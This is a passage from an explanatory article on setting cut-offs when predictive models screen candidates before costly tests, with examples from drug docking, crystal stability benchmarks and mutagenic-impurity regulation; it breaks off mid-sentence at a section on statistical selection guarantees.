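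The scores follow a four-way version of the normal model. The correlation coefficient between neighbouring stages is 0.8 in one set of simulations and 0.5 in the other. It falls by 0.1 for each further step apart, so between the first and last stages it is 0.6 in one set and 0.3 in the other.

A common rule is to advance a fixed percentage of molecules from each stage. If the first three stages each advance their top 25%, about 1,560 molecules reach the last model. This rule finds 78 of the 100 good molecules when neighbouring stages have a coefficient of 0.8, and 28 when the coefficient is 0.5.

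| Rule at the first three stages | Found at 0.8 | Cost per find at 0.8 | Found at 0.5 | Cost per find at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the top 10% | 26 | 15,385 | 6 | 66,668 |
| Pass the top 25% | 78 | 32,532 | 28 | 90,626 |
| Pass the top 50% | 98 | 159,183 | 69 | 226,089 |
| Pass the top 75% | 100 | 489,664 | 93 | 523,251 |
| Optimised cut-offs | 99 | 142,902 | 96 | 524,340 |
| Run the last model on everything | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

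The optimised cut-offs find 99 and 96 good molecules. They reduce the cost per good molecule found by about 86% and 48%, compared with running the last model on every molecule.

Woo and colleagues find these cut-offs in two steps. They first estimate the joint distribution of the scores, meaning how often each combination of four scores occurs, from a sample of molecules that all four models have scored. (In the simulation they already knew it.) For any set of cut-offs, the distribution then gives the number of molecules that reach each stage, the total cost, and the number of good molecules that survive. A computer searches for the cut-offs that find the most good molecules within a fixed budget. If there is no fixed budget, it minimises a weighted sum:

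α × (share of good molecules lost) + (1 − α) × (total cost / 400 million)

The 400 million is the number of stages times the number of molecules times the cost of the most expensive model. The optimised figures in the table use an α of 0.5, which puts a high value on good molecules. Losing one of the 100 adds as much to the sum as spending 4 million units, although running the last model on every molecule costs only 1 million units per good molecule found. A team that needed just one good molecule would choose a lower α and accept more losses.

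The 25% rule uses far fewer units per good molecule found than the optimised cut-offs do. At 0.8, it finds 78 at about 33,000 units each. The optimised cut-offs find 21 more, but each extra one takes about 550,000 units. Whether the rule is too strict therefore depends on how much another good molecule is worth.

Optimisation also has little advantage over the best fixed percentage. At 0.8, passing the top half at each stage finds 98 molecules and costs about 10% more than the optimised cut-offs, which find 99. At 0.5, passing the top 75% costs almost the same per molecule found as the optimised cut-offs. But the best percentage differs between the two cases, and Woo and colleagues point out that choosing it requires knowing how the stages relate to each other. A team that passed the top half in the second case because it had worked in the first would lose 31 of the 100 good molecules, and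 might not notice.

In this simulation, a "good" molecule is one that passes the last model, not a laboratory test. A recall of 99% therefore means that the early stages keep 99% of the molecules the last model would pass, but the last model can also be wrong. If its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the laboratory results, only about a quarter of the truly best 100 molecules would be among its top 100, and changing the earlier cut-offs could not make up for that loss.

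A second experiment in the same paper has real labels to compare with. Woo and colleagues used four existing programs to pick out long non-coding RNAs, RNA molecules that don't carry instructions for making a protein, from 104,733 human sequences. The last program, LncFinder, takes about 2.5 seconds per sequence, roughly a thousand times as long as the fastest. It flags 50,266 sequences when run on all of them. Running all four programs in turn, with optimised cut-offs, flags 48,402 and takes 44% less computing time per flagged sequence.

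The early stages lost 1,864 candidates that the last model, LncFinder, would have classed as non-coding. But recall on the sequences that the database records as non-coding fell only from 92.6% to 92.3%, or by about 140 sequences. Most of the lost candidates were sequences that LncFinder would have misclassified, so using its predictions as the standard overstated the losses in this case. The 25% rule had a recall of only 3.3%, because it passes only about 1,600 sequences to the last stage, however good the estimates are, and almost 40,000 were the kind being sought.

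### Screening more, or predicting better?

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) use the normal model to argue that drug companies have invested in the wrong thing. Companies have made screening far faster, but they often know little about how well their tests predict what a drug will do in people, which Scannell and Bosley call *predictive validity* and measure by *r*. They conclude that a gain of 0.1 in *r* is often worth more than a tenfold increase in the number of molecules screened, and sometimes as much as a hundredfold increase.

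For example, suppose 1% of molecules are good, *r* is 0.4, and a company sends on only the best-scoring 1 in 10,000. In the model, about 21% of the molecules it sends on will be good. If the company screens ten times as many molecules and sends on the same number, the cut-off tightens to 1 in 100,000 and the share rises to about 28%. If it instead screens the original number but raises *r* to 0.5, the share rises to about 35%. Reaching 35% without raising *r* would require screening about a hundred times the original number.

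A very high score can come from a good molecule or from a large error. When *r* is low, a stricter cut-off mostly selects for larger errors. Scannell and Bosley find that more screening helps a lot only when *r* is high, especially if good molecules are very rare.

The argument assumes that good candidates are rare. Scannell and Bosley say their numbers would be different late in development, when many of the remaining drugs work. Their main calculation also combines all the early tests into a single decision. In the few cases they checked with several steps, better prediction still reduced the number of candidates needed for each good one found, from 70 with three steps at an *r* of 0.6 to 14 with one step at 0.9. When they replaced the normal distribution with others, the results were often similar but sometimes different, so a 0.1 increase in *r* is not always equivalent to a tenfold increase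 in screening.

They also measure success by the share of survivors that are good. This suits a company that wants a few working drugs, but at an *r* of 0.4 the screen in the example above keeps only about 0.2% of the good molecules. If a screen keeps a fixed share of its candidates, making the list ten times longer doesn't change recall, the share of good candidates that survive, but better prediction raises it. When the screen keeps the top 20%, increasing *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the survival of the best 1% from 71% to 82%.

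Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years, even though the technology improved hugely. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the most predictive tests led to cures and so were no longer needed, which left researchers with diseases for which the tests are poor. The calculations show that a fall in *r* could have been large enough to cause the decline, but they don't show that *r* fell, because nobody knows what it was for most of those tests.

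*r* is very hard to measure accurately enough to act on the argument. If a company has both an estimate and a final result for 30 candidates, and the true *r* is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.14, which is larger than the difference the argument relies on. Most companies also have final results only for candidates that survived the screen, which tends to lower the measured *r*. Allred (1991), in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, demonstrates this with invented scores for 1,000 people. *r* is 0.52 for the whole group, 0.39 without people who scored below 10 out of 50 on the test, and 0.28 without those who scored below 20. Statistical corrections exist, but a team that skips them could abandon a useful predictor because it looks weak among the surviving candidates.

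### Why the survivors disappoint

Candidates that pass a screen tend to do worse in the costly test than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. An estimate can be high because the candidate is good or because the error happened to favour it. Choosing the highest estimates selects for both, but only the candidate's quality carries over to the test. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

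The paper's simplest example has three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimates are right on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option will get, on average, 0.85 less than they expected.

The effect shrinks when one option is clearly the best, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaces figures that came from a simulation error. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported. At two standard deviations it is 0.21, even though the person picks the best option 92% of the time.

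The remedy is to pull each estimate back towards the average before believing it, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. If the estimate equals the true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves, the best guess is:

expected true value = average + *r*² × (estimate − average)

Suppose solvents have an average yield of 10%, and the true yields and the errors in the estimates each have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Then *r*² is 0.5, and we should expect a solvent with an estimated yield of 24% to give 17%.

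The formula needs no further correction for the number of candidates screened. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proves that selecting on the estimate leaves the best guess unchanged if the assumed spread of true values is right. If that spread is wrong, the shrunken estimates will be wrong too, so the paper stresses checking it.

If all the estimates are equally reliable, shrinkage lowers the engineer's expectations but doesn't change the ranking. The screen still rejects the same bottom 80%, including the same good candidates. A disappointing result is weak evidence that the cut-off was too loose, because even the right cut-off will lead to disappointing results.

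The ranking can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose solvent A has an estimated yield of 24% with a typical error of 10 points, and solvent B has an estimated yield of 18% with a typical error of 2.5 points. Shrinkage lowers these estimates to 12.8% for A and 16.4% for B, so B is the better choice if an engineer can run only one experiment. Both have about a 5% chance of a true yield above 20%, but A has about a 0.3% chance of a yield above 25%, roughly fifty times B's. A screen that ranks by expected value can therefore drop poorly understood candidates that had the best chance of being outstanding.

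### What the normal model hides

The same *r* can result from very different patterns of error. Two of Allred's invented data sets both have an *r* of 0.65. In one, everyone with a high test score performs well, but people with low scores range from terrible to excellent. In the other, everyone with a low score performs badly, and the high scorers vary. With a cut-off in the middle, both tests give the same share of correct decisions, but the first produces many false rejections and almost no false acceptances. The second produces many false acceptances but no false rejections, so it is the only one that would be safe for excluding people.

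The model also treats each candidate's error as independent, but similar candidates often share an error, as with modified UNIFAC's low estimates for alkanes in water. Suppose an estimator has an *r* of 0.8 but underestimates one chemical family by two standard deviations. If the screen keeps the top 20%, the share of the best 1% that survives falls from 98% to about 13% within that family. If the family makes up 2% of the list, the overall *r* falls only from 0.80 to about 0.77, so the problem would be very hard to see in an average.

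Shared errors also remove the protection of having several good candidates. If five equally good candidates each have a 71% chance of surviving the cut-off and their errors are independent, the chance of losing all five is about 0.2%. If they share the same error, they survive or fail together, so the chance rises to 29%.

Repeating the prediction won't reveal an error of this kind. Scannell and Bosley describe it as a signal specific to the model, real and repeatable but unrelated to the outcome. They found that adding a second predictor can even lower the share of good candidates among the survivors, if it agrees closely with the first but follows the true outcome poorly. Two programs built on the same measurements may well agree because they share such an error, and their agreement is then weak evidence that a rejected candidate was bad.

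The other problem is *fat tails*, meaning that extreme values occur more often than in a bell curve. If the errors have fat tails, some of the highest estimates will come from huge errors, and the shrinkage formula doesn't pull them far enough toward the average. Beyond a certain point, a higher estimate can even suggest a lower true value. If the true values have fat tails instead, the formula pulls extreme estimates too far toward the average, and one lost candidate may have been worth more than all the survivors together.

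Fat-tailed errors also make a generous cut-off less safe than the normal model implies. With an *r* of 0.8 and a screen that keeps the top 40%, that model predicts a loss of only 0.15% of the best 1%. If 3% of the estimates are worthless, perhaps because the software misread the structure of the molecule, the screen drops 60% of the candidates with those estimates, however good they are. The total loss then rises to almost 2%, about thirteen times as much. To get back to 0.15%, the screen would have to keep about 95% of the list.

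## What happened when rejected candidates were tested anyway?

Researchers who test rejected candidates often find some that should have been kept, but the number varies greatly. The leading model for predicting which crystals are stable wrongly rejects about 6% of the stable ones. In a large collection of drug-company chemicals, about 39% of the mutagens had been predicted non-mutagenic by both of two computer predictions. In a search for molecules that bind to a brain receptor, none of the 106 lowest-scoring molecules that chemists tested were active, but hundreds of thousands of active ones probably ranked too low for anyone to test.

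### What goes wrong when only the survivors are tested

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive test than patients who test negative. For example, doctors recommend a prostate biopsy only for men whose blood level of prostate-specific antigen is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out that this leaves little information about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

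Suppose 200 of 2,000 people have a disease, and a screening test flags 500 people, including 120 of the 200 who have the disease. Doctors give the definitive test to everyone flagged and to one in ten of the rest.

| Screening result | Definitive test? | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Yes | 120 | 380 | 500 |
| Not flagged | Yes | 8 | 142 | 150 |
| Not flagged | No | 72 | 1,278 | 1,350 |

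The true recall is 120 out of 200, or 60%. But the doctors know of only 128 ill people, so recall appears to be 94%. If they had tested nobody in the unflagged group, it would appear to be 100%, however bad the screening test was. With healthy people, the screening test appears worse than it is. It correctly leaves 79% of them unflagged, but only 27% of the healthy people who had the definitive test. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes both distortions.

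Missing results also lower the measured correlation coefficient, as in Allred's invented test scores. A team that tests only survivors can therefore underestimate both how strong its predictor is and how many good candidates it loses.

Begg and Greenes proposed a simple correction. If 8 of the 150 unflagged people who had the definitive test were ill, about 80 of all 1,500 probably are, which brings recall back to 60%. This assumes that the 150 were typical of the unflagged group, but doctors may have tested them because they had symptoms. The estimate also depends on just eight ill people. If chance had put four ill people in the sample, the estimated recall would be 75%, and with twelve it would be 50%. The prostate paper concluded from simulations that such corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives (the medical term for false rejections).

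Even a study designed to measure a test's accuracy may not give the definitive test to everyone the first test cleared. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive X-ray test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites several reviews of this problem, known as verification bias. One found that 26% of 145 studies from 1976–1980 had verification bias that their authors had not recognised, and another found it in 31 of 33 studies of coronary artery disease. Those reviews are old, and practice may have improved since.

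### Testing molecules with bad docking scores

In virtual screening, chemists use software to estimate how well each molecule fits a protein, which is called *docking*, and normally test only the molecules that fit best. In an experiment published in 2019, researchers deliberately tested worse ones too. They docked 138 million molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor, a protein on nerve cells. Almost none of these molecules had been made before, but a supplier could make them to order using known reactions.

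A more negative docking score means a better predicted fit. The researchers divided the scores into twelve bands, from excellent to unconvincing, and chose 589 molecules from all twelve, excluding any that resembled known drugs for related receptors. The supplier made 549 of them. The researchers counted a molecule as active if, at a fixed concentration, it displaced more than half of a radioactive marker from the receptor.

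| Docking score (kcal/mol) | Share of tested molecules that were active |
|---|---|
| −65 or better | 22–26% |
| About −54 | 12% |
| −43 to −35 (three bands) | 0 of 106 |

The score was informative. The researchers multiplied the hit rate in each band by the number of molecules in it, and estimated that the library held about 453,000 active molecules (95% range 188,000 to 1,035,000), or about 0.3% of the total. A molecule from the top bands was therefore more than seventy times as likely to be active as one drawn at random.

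A normal screen would still have missed almost all of the active molecules. Even a chemist who tested the top 1,000, far more than usual, would have found only about 240 of the 453,000. On the researchers' fitted curve, the molecule ranked two-millionth still had about a 5% chance of being active. The hit rate declines so gradually in this region that no cut-off separates active molecules from inactive ones.

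The zero in the bottom row is compatible with a true hit rate of just under 3%, since 106 tests at that rate would still produce no hits about one time in twenty. Most of the library also scored worse than anything the researchers tested, including about 84 million molecules with scores worse than −30. The estimate of 453,000 assumes that none of these 84 million are active. If 0.5% were, the total would nearly double.

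The researchers also tried grouping similar molecules and docking only one from each group, which reduced computing time 22-fold. They had already confirmed 47 active molecules among the 3,000 top-ranked ones. When other members of the same groups replaced these molecules, the replacements ranked 1.1 million places lower on average, and only two of the original active families remained. The best representative of a group depends on the protein, and nobody can identify it without docking the whole group.

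Later experiments have tested more molecules, but mostly high-ranking ones. In the 2019 work, the same team had also docked 99 million molecules against AmpC, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy antibiotics, and 5 of the 44 they tested worked. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports docking 1.7 billion molecules against the same enzyme and testing 1,521. The hit rate doubled, the researchers found fifty times as many inhibitors, and hit rates again rose steadily with the score. When they drew smaller samples from the 1,521, the hit rate stabilized only once a sample included several hundred molecules. The earlier hit rate of 11% therefore looks unreliable, since 5 successes in 44 tests are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 4% to 25%. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* found the same rise with score for another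 receptor, although its smaller comparison screen tested only 34 molecules.

Newer AI methods don't automatically rank these molecules better than docking does. *Co-folding* models predict the shape of a protein and a small molecule together. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* compared two of them with docking on 1,293 high-ranking AmpC molecules, of which 247 were true inhibitors. Given a random inhibitor and non-inhibitor, docking gave the inhibitor the better score 76.5% of the time, compared with 68.1% for Boltz-2 and 60.5% for AlphaFold 3. If anything, the comparison disadvantaged docking, because the molecules had already passed a docking screen and so their docking scores varied less than those of the whole library.

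*Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* used a second scoring method to flag molecules whose good docking scores were probably mistakes. The researchers made and tested 39 flagged molecules and 89 plausible ones. None of the 39 detectably inhibited AmpC, while 57% of the 89 did. The true share of active molecules among those flagged could still be as high as about 7%, but even at that rate the second method would have lost only about three active molecules while keeping 51. Few screens have such direct evidence about the molecules they reject. By early 2025, one public database covering docking campaigns against 11 proteins listed 6.3 billion docked molecules and laboratory results for 3,729 of them, or about one in 1.7 million.

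### Why accurate predictions can still misclassify crystals

Materials scientists can count every false rejection when the full test is itself a calculation. When they search for new crystals for batteries, solar cells and electronics, they first ask whether a crystal would be stable. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known crystals. The energy difference, measured in electronvolts (eV) per atom, is called the crystal's distance from stability, and the cut-off for stability is zero.

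The usual way to calculate this energy is *density functional theory* (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that has used up to 45% of the computing time on a British national supercomputer. Machine-learning models can estimate the energy much faster. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) introduced Matbench Discovery, a benchmark that measures how well such models screen crystals before DFT. The test set has about 215,000 crystals, of which about 33,000 are stable, a base rate of 15%. Every crystal in the set has a DFT result, so there is no verification bias.

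Researchers usually judge these models by their average error, which can be misleading here because so many crystals lie close to the limit. Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve and average 0.02 eV in size. The model has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of wrongly predicting that a crystal 0.10 eV on the stable side of the limit is unstable. For a crystal only 0.01 eV on the stable side, the chance is about 35%. If most candidates are that close to the limit, the model will make many wrong decisions despite its small average error. Riebesell and colleagues call the region where the average error is larger than the distance to the limit the "triangle of peril".

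The figures in the next table come from Riebesell and colleagues, Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics*, and the latest Matbench Discovery leaderboard, whose newest entries are from 31 October 2026. Precision is the share of crystals predicted to be stable that really are.

| Model | Added | Average error (eV per atom) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voronoi RF | Nov 2022 | 0.148 | 54% | 24% |
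| M3GNet | Sept 2022 | 0.075 | 80% | 44% |
| MatterSim v1 5M | Dec 2024 | 0.024 | 83% | 90% |
| AlphaNet-v1 | May 2025 | 0.024 | 92% | 88% |
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | Oct 2026 | 0.017 | 94% | 93% |

MatterSim wrongly rejects 17% of the stable crystals and AlphaNet 8%, but their average error is the same, so a team choosing on that measure would have had no reason to prefer either. Voronoi RF has a higher average error than the 0.124 that comes from predicting the same value for every crystal. It still finds stable crystals more often than chance because it correctly identifies some that are far from the limit.

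A search that used the 2026 model would run DFT on about 33,000 candidates instead of 215,000 and miss only about 2,000 of the 33,000 stable crystals. Errors near the limit matter even less to a team that ranks the candidates and can run only some of the calculations. An earlier leading model, EquiformerV2 + DeNS, had a precision of about 97% on the 10,000 crystals it ranked as most stable, though a team that tested only those would miss about 70% of the stable crystals.

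Large errors also remain a concern. When errors follow a bell curve, the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, is about 1.25 times the average error. For eSEN-30M-OAM, one of the strongest models of 2025, the ratio was 3.7 (0.067 against 0.018). This suggests that very large errors are more common than a bell curve would predict, so loosening the cut-off slightly would recover wrongly rejected crystals near the limit but not those with huge errors.

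Stability is also difficult to predict because Matbench Discovery compares each predicted energy with a fixed limit calculated by DFT, not with the model's other predictions. Comparing the predictions with each other would partly cancel the errors that similar crystals share, as it did for the two ketones. With a fixed limit, a model that overestimates the energy of every compound containing a particular element could reject most of the stable compounds that contain it. Comparing with a fixed limit is the right test for a screen that comes before DFT, because DFT results will set the limit there too.

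A laboratory may be unable to make a crystal that passes DFT. Riebesell and colleagues mention that real atoms may be more disordered than the calculation assumes, and that some apparently stable structures would fall apart if their atoms moved slightly. Recall here means agreement with the last model in the sequence, as it does in Woo and colleagues' four-stage pipeline.

### When a prediction replaces the test

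ICH M7, the guideline on mutagenic impurities in drugs, was the first international guideline to formally accept predictions in place of biological tests when judging risks to human health, according to *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals*.

The current version, ICH's *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), requires manufacturers to search databases and the literature for existing results first. If there are none, they may use the two predictions, which must follow international validation principles. One principle is that there must be a way to tell when a chemical is outside the range where a model's predictions are reliable. Expert review of the predictions is allowed "if warranted" but isn't compulsory after two clear negatives. The guideline doesn't cover biological products, herbal products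 or drugs for advanced cancer, and it calls for separate, usually stricter limits for a few extremely potent families such as N-nitroso compounds.

In the company data that Amberg and colleagues collected, about 39% of the mutagens for which both prediction methods gave a clear answer were predicted to be non-mutagenic by both. Even if half of these apparent misses were errors in the Ames test, the two methods would still both have missed about 24% of the true mutagens.

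If companies tested mainly suspicious impurities, the resulting verification bias could distort the results in two directions. If alert-free impurities are missing from the data, the predictions missed more mutagens than the data can show, and true recall is below 61%. If companies tested the few alert-free impurities because something else about them looked suspicious, the 8.1% share of mutagens among chemicals with two clean predictions is too high for an ordinary impurity. Both effects are probably weaker than in the prostate example because the collection also includes many drug molecules and starting materials, but these data can't show which effect is larger.

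Amberg and colleagues also counted the mutagens among chemicals outside a model's range:

| Statistical model | Expert rules | Chemicals | Share that were mutagens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | 7,978 | 8.1% |
| Out of range, but estimated chance below 0.2 | Negative | 1,415 | 8.8% |
| Out of range, estimated chance 0.2–0.4 | Negative | 339 | 17.1% |
| Out of range | Out of range | 1,558 | 11.8% |

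A low estimate was almost as reassuring outside the range as inside it. A middling estimate outside the range was uninformative, because the 17.1% rate is practically the base rate of the whole collection. The range check therefore excludes some useful predictions, but ignoring it whenever the rules raise no alert would be a mistake.

Out-of-range results are common. They occurred for 18% of the impurities in new drugs approved in the United States in 2016 and 2017. Companies resolved 70% of these cases with expert knowledge and 6% with another model. They tested or controlled the impurity in 21% and did nothing further in 3%. According to *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship*, the guideline sets no specific strategy for the expert judgements. When the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed its own predictions, experts changed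 61% of the inconclusive ones to negative and 11% to positive. The share of mutagens that still get through after such a review would be the useful figure, but Amberg and colleagues measured only the software.

Regulators can accept a fairly high miss rate partly because the doses are small. ICH limits a suspected mutagen to 1.5 micrograms a day in long-term treatment, which is meant to keep the extra risk to at most one cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime. ICH says the true risk is probably much lower because the calculation is deliberately pessimistic. However, a missed mutagen isn't subject to this limit. Two clean predictions are enough at doses of up to 1 milligram a day, about 670 times as much. ICH asks for a fresh evaluation if good new studies show that an impurity in a marketed drug is a mutagen, but it recommends no test that would provide this evidence for an impurity with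 two clean predictions.

### How the three cases compare

| | Molecules for the D4 receptor | Stable crystals | Mutagenic impurities |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers tested | 549 of 138 million, across a range of scores | All 215,000, by DFT | 15,886 chemicals that companies had already tested |
| Base rate | About 0.3% (estimated) | 15% | 17% |
| Share of the sought candidates lost | Over 99.9% if chemists test the top 1,000 | 6% with the leading 2026 model | About 39% with two clean predictions |
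| Cost of a miss | Usually small, since many others work | One possible material | A mutagen treated as harmless |
| Within the predictor's range? | Chosen to be unlike known drugs | New crystals, mostly of known structural types | Both models gave a clear answer for 63% |

The loss in the first column comes mainly from the budget and would remain large even with perfect scores, so it is weak evidence about the quality of docking. It also matters least, because a drug project needs only a few good starting points, and the D4 screen produced one of the most potent and selective molecules ever found for that receptor. The 39% is more serious, because a safety screen is supposed to find all the mutagens and compounds predicted to be clean are not investigated further.

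Docking had less trouble than expected with molecules unlike earlier examples. The software scores the physical fit between a molecule and a protein, and the AmpC screen found a type of inhibitor that was new for that enzyme. Models that learn from data depend more on having similar cases in their training data. On the Matbench Discovery leaderboard, a version of EquiformerV3 trained on 146,000 crystals has a recall of about 89% and a precision of 84%, while a version trained on 6.6 million reaches 93% on both.

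The crystal results also depend on stable crystals being unusually common among the candidates. *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (2020) warned that tests of earlier models greatly understated the false positives to expect in a real search, where stable compounds are much rarer. Riebesell and colleagues expect the share of undiscovered stable crystals to fall as searches continue. If stable crystals fell from 15% to 1.5% of candidates and the leading model kept the same error rates, its recall would still be 94%, but its precision would drop from 93% to about 54%. Almost half of the DFT calculations would then go to unstable crystals, and tightening the cut-off to reduce that number would exclude more of the stable ones.

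## Where should the cut-off be set, and how can its losses be checked?

A candidate is worth testing if its chance of being good, multiplied by the value of finding a good one, is greater than the cost of the test. This rule gives a cut-off, but it relies on probabilities that may be wrong. The most direct way to check them is to test a random sample of the rejects.

### Comparing the cost of a test with the value of a success

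Suppose a test costs $20,000 and a good candidate is worth $2,000,000. If *p* is the probability that a candidate with a given estimate is good, testing it gains *p* × $2,000,000 − $20,000 on average, while dropping it gains nothing. Testing is therefore worthwhile when:

*p* > 20,000 / 2,000,000 = 1%

Only candidates with less than a 1% chance of success should be dropped. A candidate with a 3% chance will almost certainly fail, but testing it still gains $40,000 on average.

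To turn this into a cut-off, an engineer needs to know *p* for each estimate. One way to find it is to take past candidates that have both an estimate and a test result, group those with similar estimates, and work out the share of good ones in each group. Another is to calculate it from the normal model. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are good and the estimates have an *r* of 0.5. In the model, *p* reaches 1% at an estimate 0.62 standard deviations above the average, so the screen should keep about 27% of the list.

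| Share kept | Good candidates found | Cost of tests | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | $10 million | $61 million |
| 20% | 71 | $40 million | $102 million |
| 27% | 79 | $53 million | $104 million |
| 55% | 95 | $110 million | $80 million |
| 100% | 100 | $200 million | 0 |

The best cut-off still loses 21 of the 100 good candidates. Finding them would mean testing all 7,333 rejects, at about $7 million for each good candidate found. The exact cut-off matters little here, since keeping 20% of candidates instead of 27% costs only about $2 million, though keeping just 5% costs $43 million.

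The calculation assumes a single screen. Anyone using several in a row has to choose the cut-offs together, as Woo and colleagues did. In a safety screen, the value of a success is the harm the test would prevent, so a catastrophic harm can justify testing even when the probability of success is far below 1%.

### Why an uncertain candidate can deserve a test

The rule also assumes that every success is worth another $2,000,000. An engineer who will use only one solvent gains from a further test only if it turns up something better than the best solvent found so far. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem by giving each candidate a *reservation value*, *z*. Suppose the engineer already has a solvent worth *z*. If a new candidate turns out to be worth *x*, it adds *x* − *z* when *x* is larger and nothing otherwise. The reservation value is the *z*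 at which this average gain just pays for the test:

cost of the test = average of max(*x* − *z*, 0)

Weitzman proved that the best strategy is to test the candidate with the highest reservation value first, and to stop once the best result so far is higher than every remaining reservation value. (His full equation also allows for tests that take time.)

| | Solvent A | Solvent B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values | $400,000 or $500,000, equally likely | $2,000,000 with a 10% chance, otherwise nothing |
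| Average value | $450,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of the test | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Equation for *z* | 0.5 × (500,000 − *z*) = 20,000 | 0.1 × (2,000,000 − *z*) = 20,000 |
| Reservation value | $460,000 | $1,800,000 |

Solvent B should be tested first, although its average value is less than half of A's. Testing B first, and A only if B fails, gains $567,000 on average. Testing A first gains $565,000, because the engineer will want to test B afterwards whatever A turns out to be worth. The order therefore matters very little, but a screen that rejected B for its low average would leave only A and reduce the average gain to $430,000.

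The reservation value depends only on results above *z*. B's 90% chance of failure matters because it makes success rarer, but how badly a failed solvent performs does not, since nobody has to use it. The same reasoning applies to the earlier pair of solvents, whose estimated yields of 24% and 18% shrank to 12.8% and 16.4%. If the engineer can test both but will use only one, the less certain solvent, now at 12.8%, should be tested first if a test costs less than the value of about 0.2 percentage points of yield.

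If a candidate either succeeds, with a value of *R*, or is worth nothing, the equation reduces to *z* = *R* − cost / *p*. This is positive only when *p* × *R* exceeds the cost, so the simple rule applies to an engineer who has no working candidate yet.

Weitzman lists several things the model leaves out that are common in a laboratory, including parallel tests, deadlines, aversion to risk, and candidates whose results carry information about each other. An engineer who can run only one test, for example, should choose A, which gains $430,000, rather than B, which gains $180,000. In the model, a candidate also cannot be used without being tested, and Doval, an economist who has studied the same problem, attributes the rule's simplicity to this assumption. If the company could adopt A untested, it would save the $20,000 for A's test whenever B failed, since even A's worse result is better than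 having no solvent.

### Leaving a margin for error

Many screens compare an estimate with a fixed threshold, such as the 120 °C limit on a solvent's boiling point. With a *guard band*, a margin beyond the threshold, the screen drops a candidate only if even the optimistic end of its likely range misses the threshold.

Suppose the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. A one-sided 95% margin is then about 16 degrees, so the screen drops only solvents with estimates above 136 °C. For 1-butanol, which boils at 117.7 °C, the margin lowers the chance of a false rejection from 41% to 3%. The margin also lets through more unsuitable solvents. One that boils at 125 °C has an 87% chance of passing, up from 31%.

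*Conformal prediction* sets the margin without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. The engineer takes 99 solvents with measured boiling points, works out how far each estimate was too high, and uses the fifth-largest of these errors as the margin. If a new solvent is like the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 5% chance of being one of the five largest and exceeding the margin.

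That 5% is an average over all candidates. If only 1% of them are good, the margin could fail for every good one and still hold for 99% of the list. This is a realistic risk because many fitted models pull extreme values towards the average, and the best candidates have extreme values. An engineer who wants to protect good candidates should therefore set the cut-off using known good ones.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, work out when lawyers reviewing documents ranked by software can stop reading. Before starting, the lawyers find a random sample of the relevant documents. They then read down the ranking until they have reached a set number of the sampled documents. The table gives that number for 95% confidence in a recall of at least 80%.

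| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must reach |
|---|---|
| 14 | 14 |
| 22 | 21 |
| 50 | 45 |
| 158 | 135 |
| 457 | 380 |

With a sample of 14 documents, the review must reach all of them, because a review with a recall of 80% would do so only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). A larger sample lets the lawyers stop earlier. Lewis and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times with each sample size for one category of documents. The most expensive review with a sample of 14 cost 14 times as much as the most expensive one with a sample of 30.

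The same calculation works for a cut-off on any fixed ranking of candidates, but the sample of good candidates has to be random. If 1% of candidates are good, finding 50 good ones takes about 5,000 tests on randomly chosen candidates. Using the survivors of an earlier screen instead would make recall look too high, an error known as verification bias.

A guard band and the cost rule can give very different cut-offs. In the example with 10,000 candidates, a band that gave a candidate exactly at the bar a 99% chance of passing would keep about 80% of the list, while the cost rule would keep 27%. The guard band doesn't account for how rare good candidates are or what they are worth. It is better suited to a systematic reviewer who needs nearly every relevant study than to an engineer who pays for each test.

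### Guarantees, and the errors they cover

Some selection methods come with a proof that a particular error will stay below a chosen rate. Simulation engineers have used one kind for decades to choose among designs whose results vary from run to run. The example in Goldsman and Nelson (2001), *Statistical Selection of the Best System*, is a choice among 25 inventory policies for a warehouse, where a difference of less than $10,000 in expected profit doesn't matter. The engineers simulate each policy a few times and drop any policy whose average profit is below another's by more than this margin:

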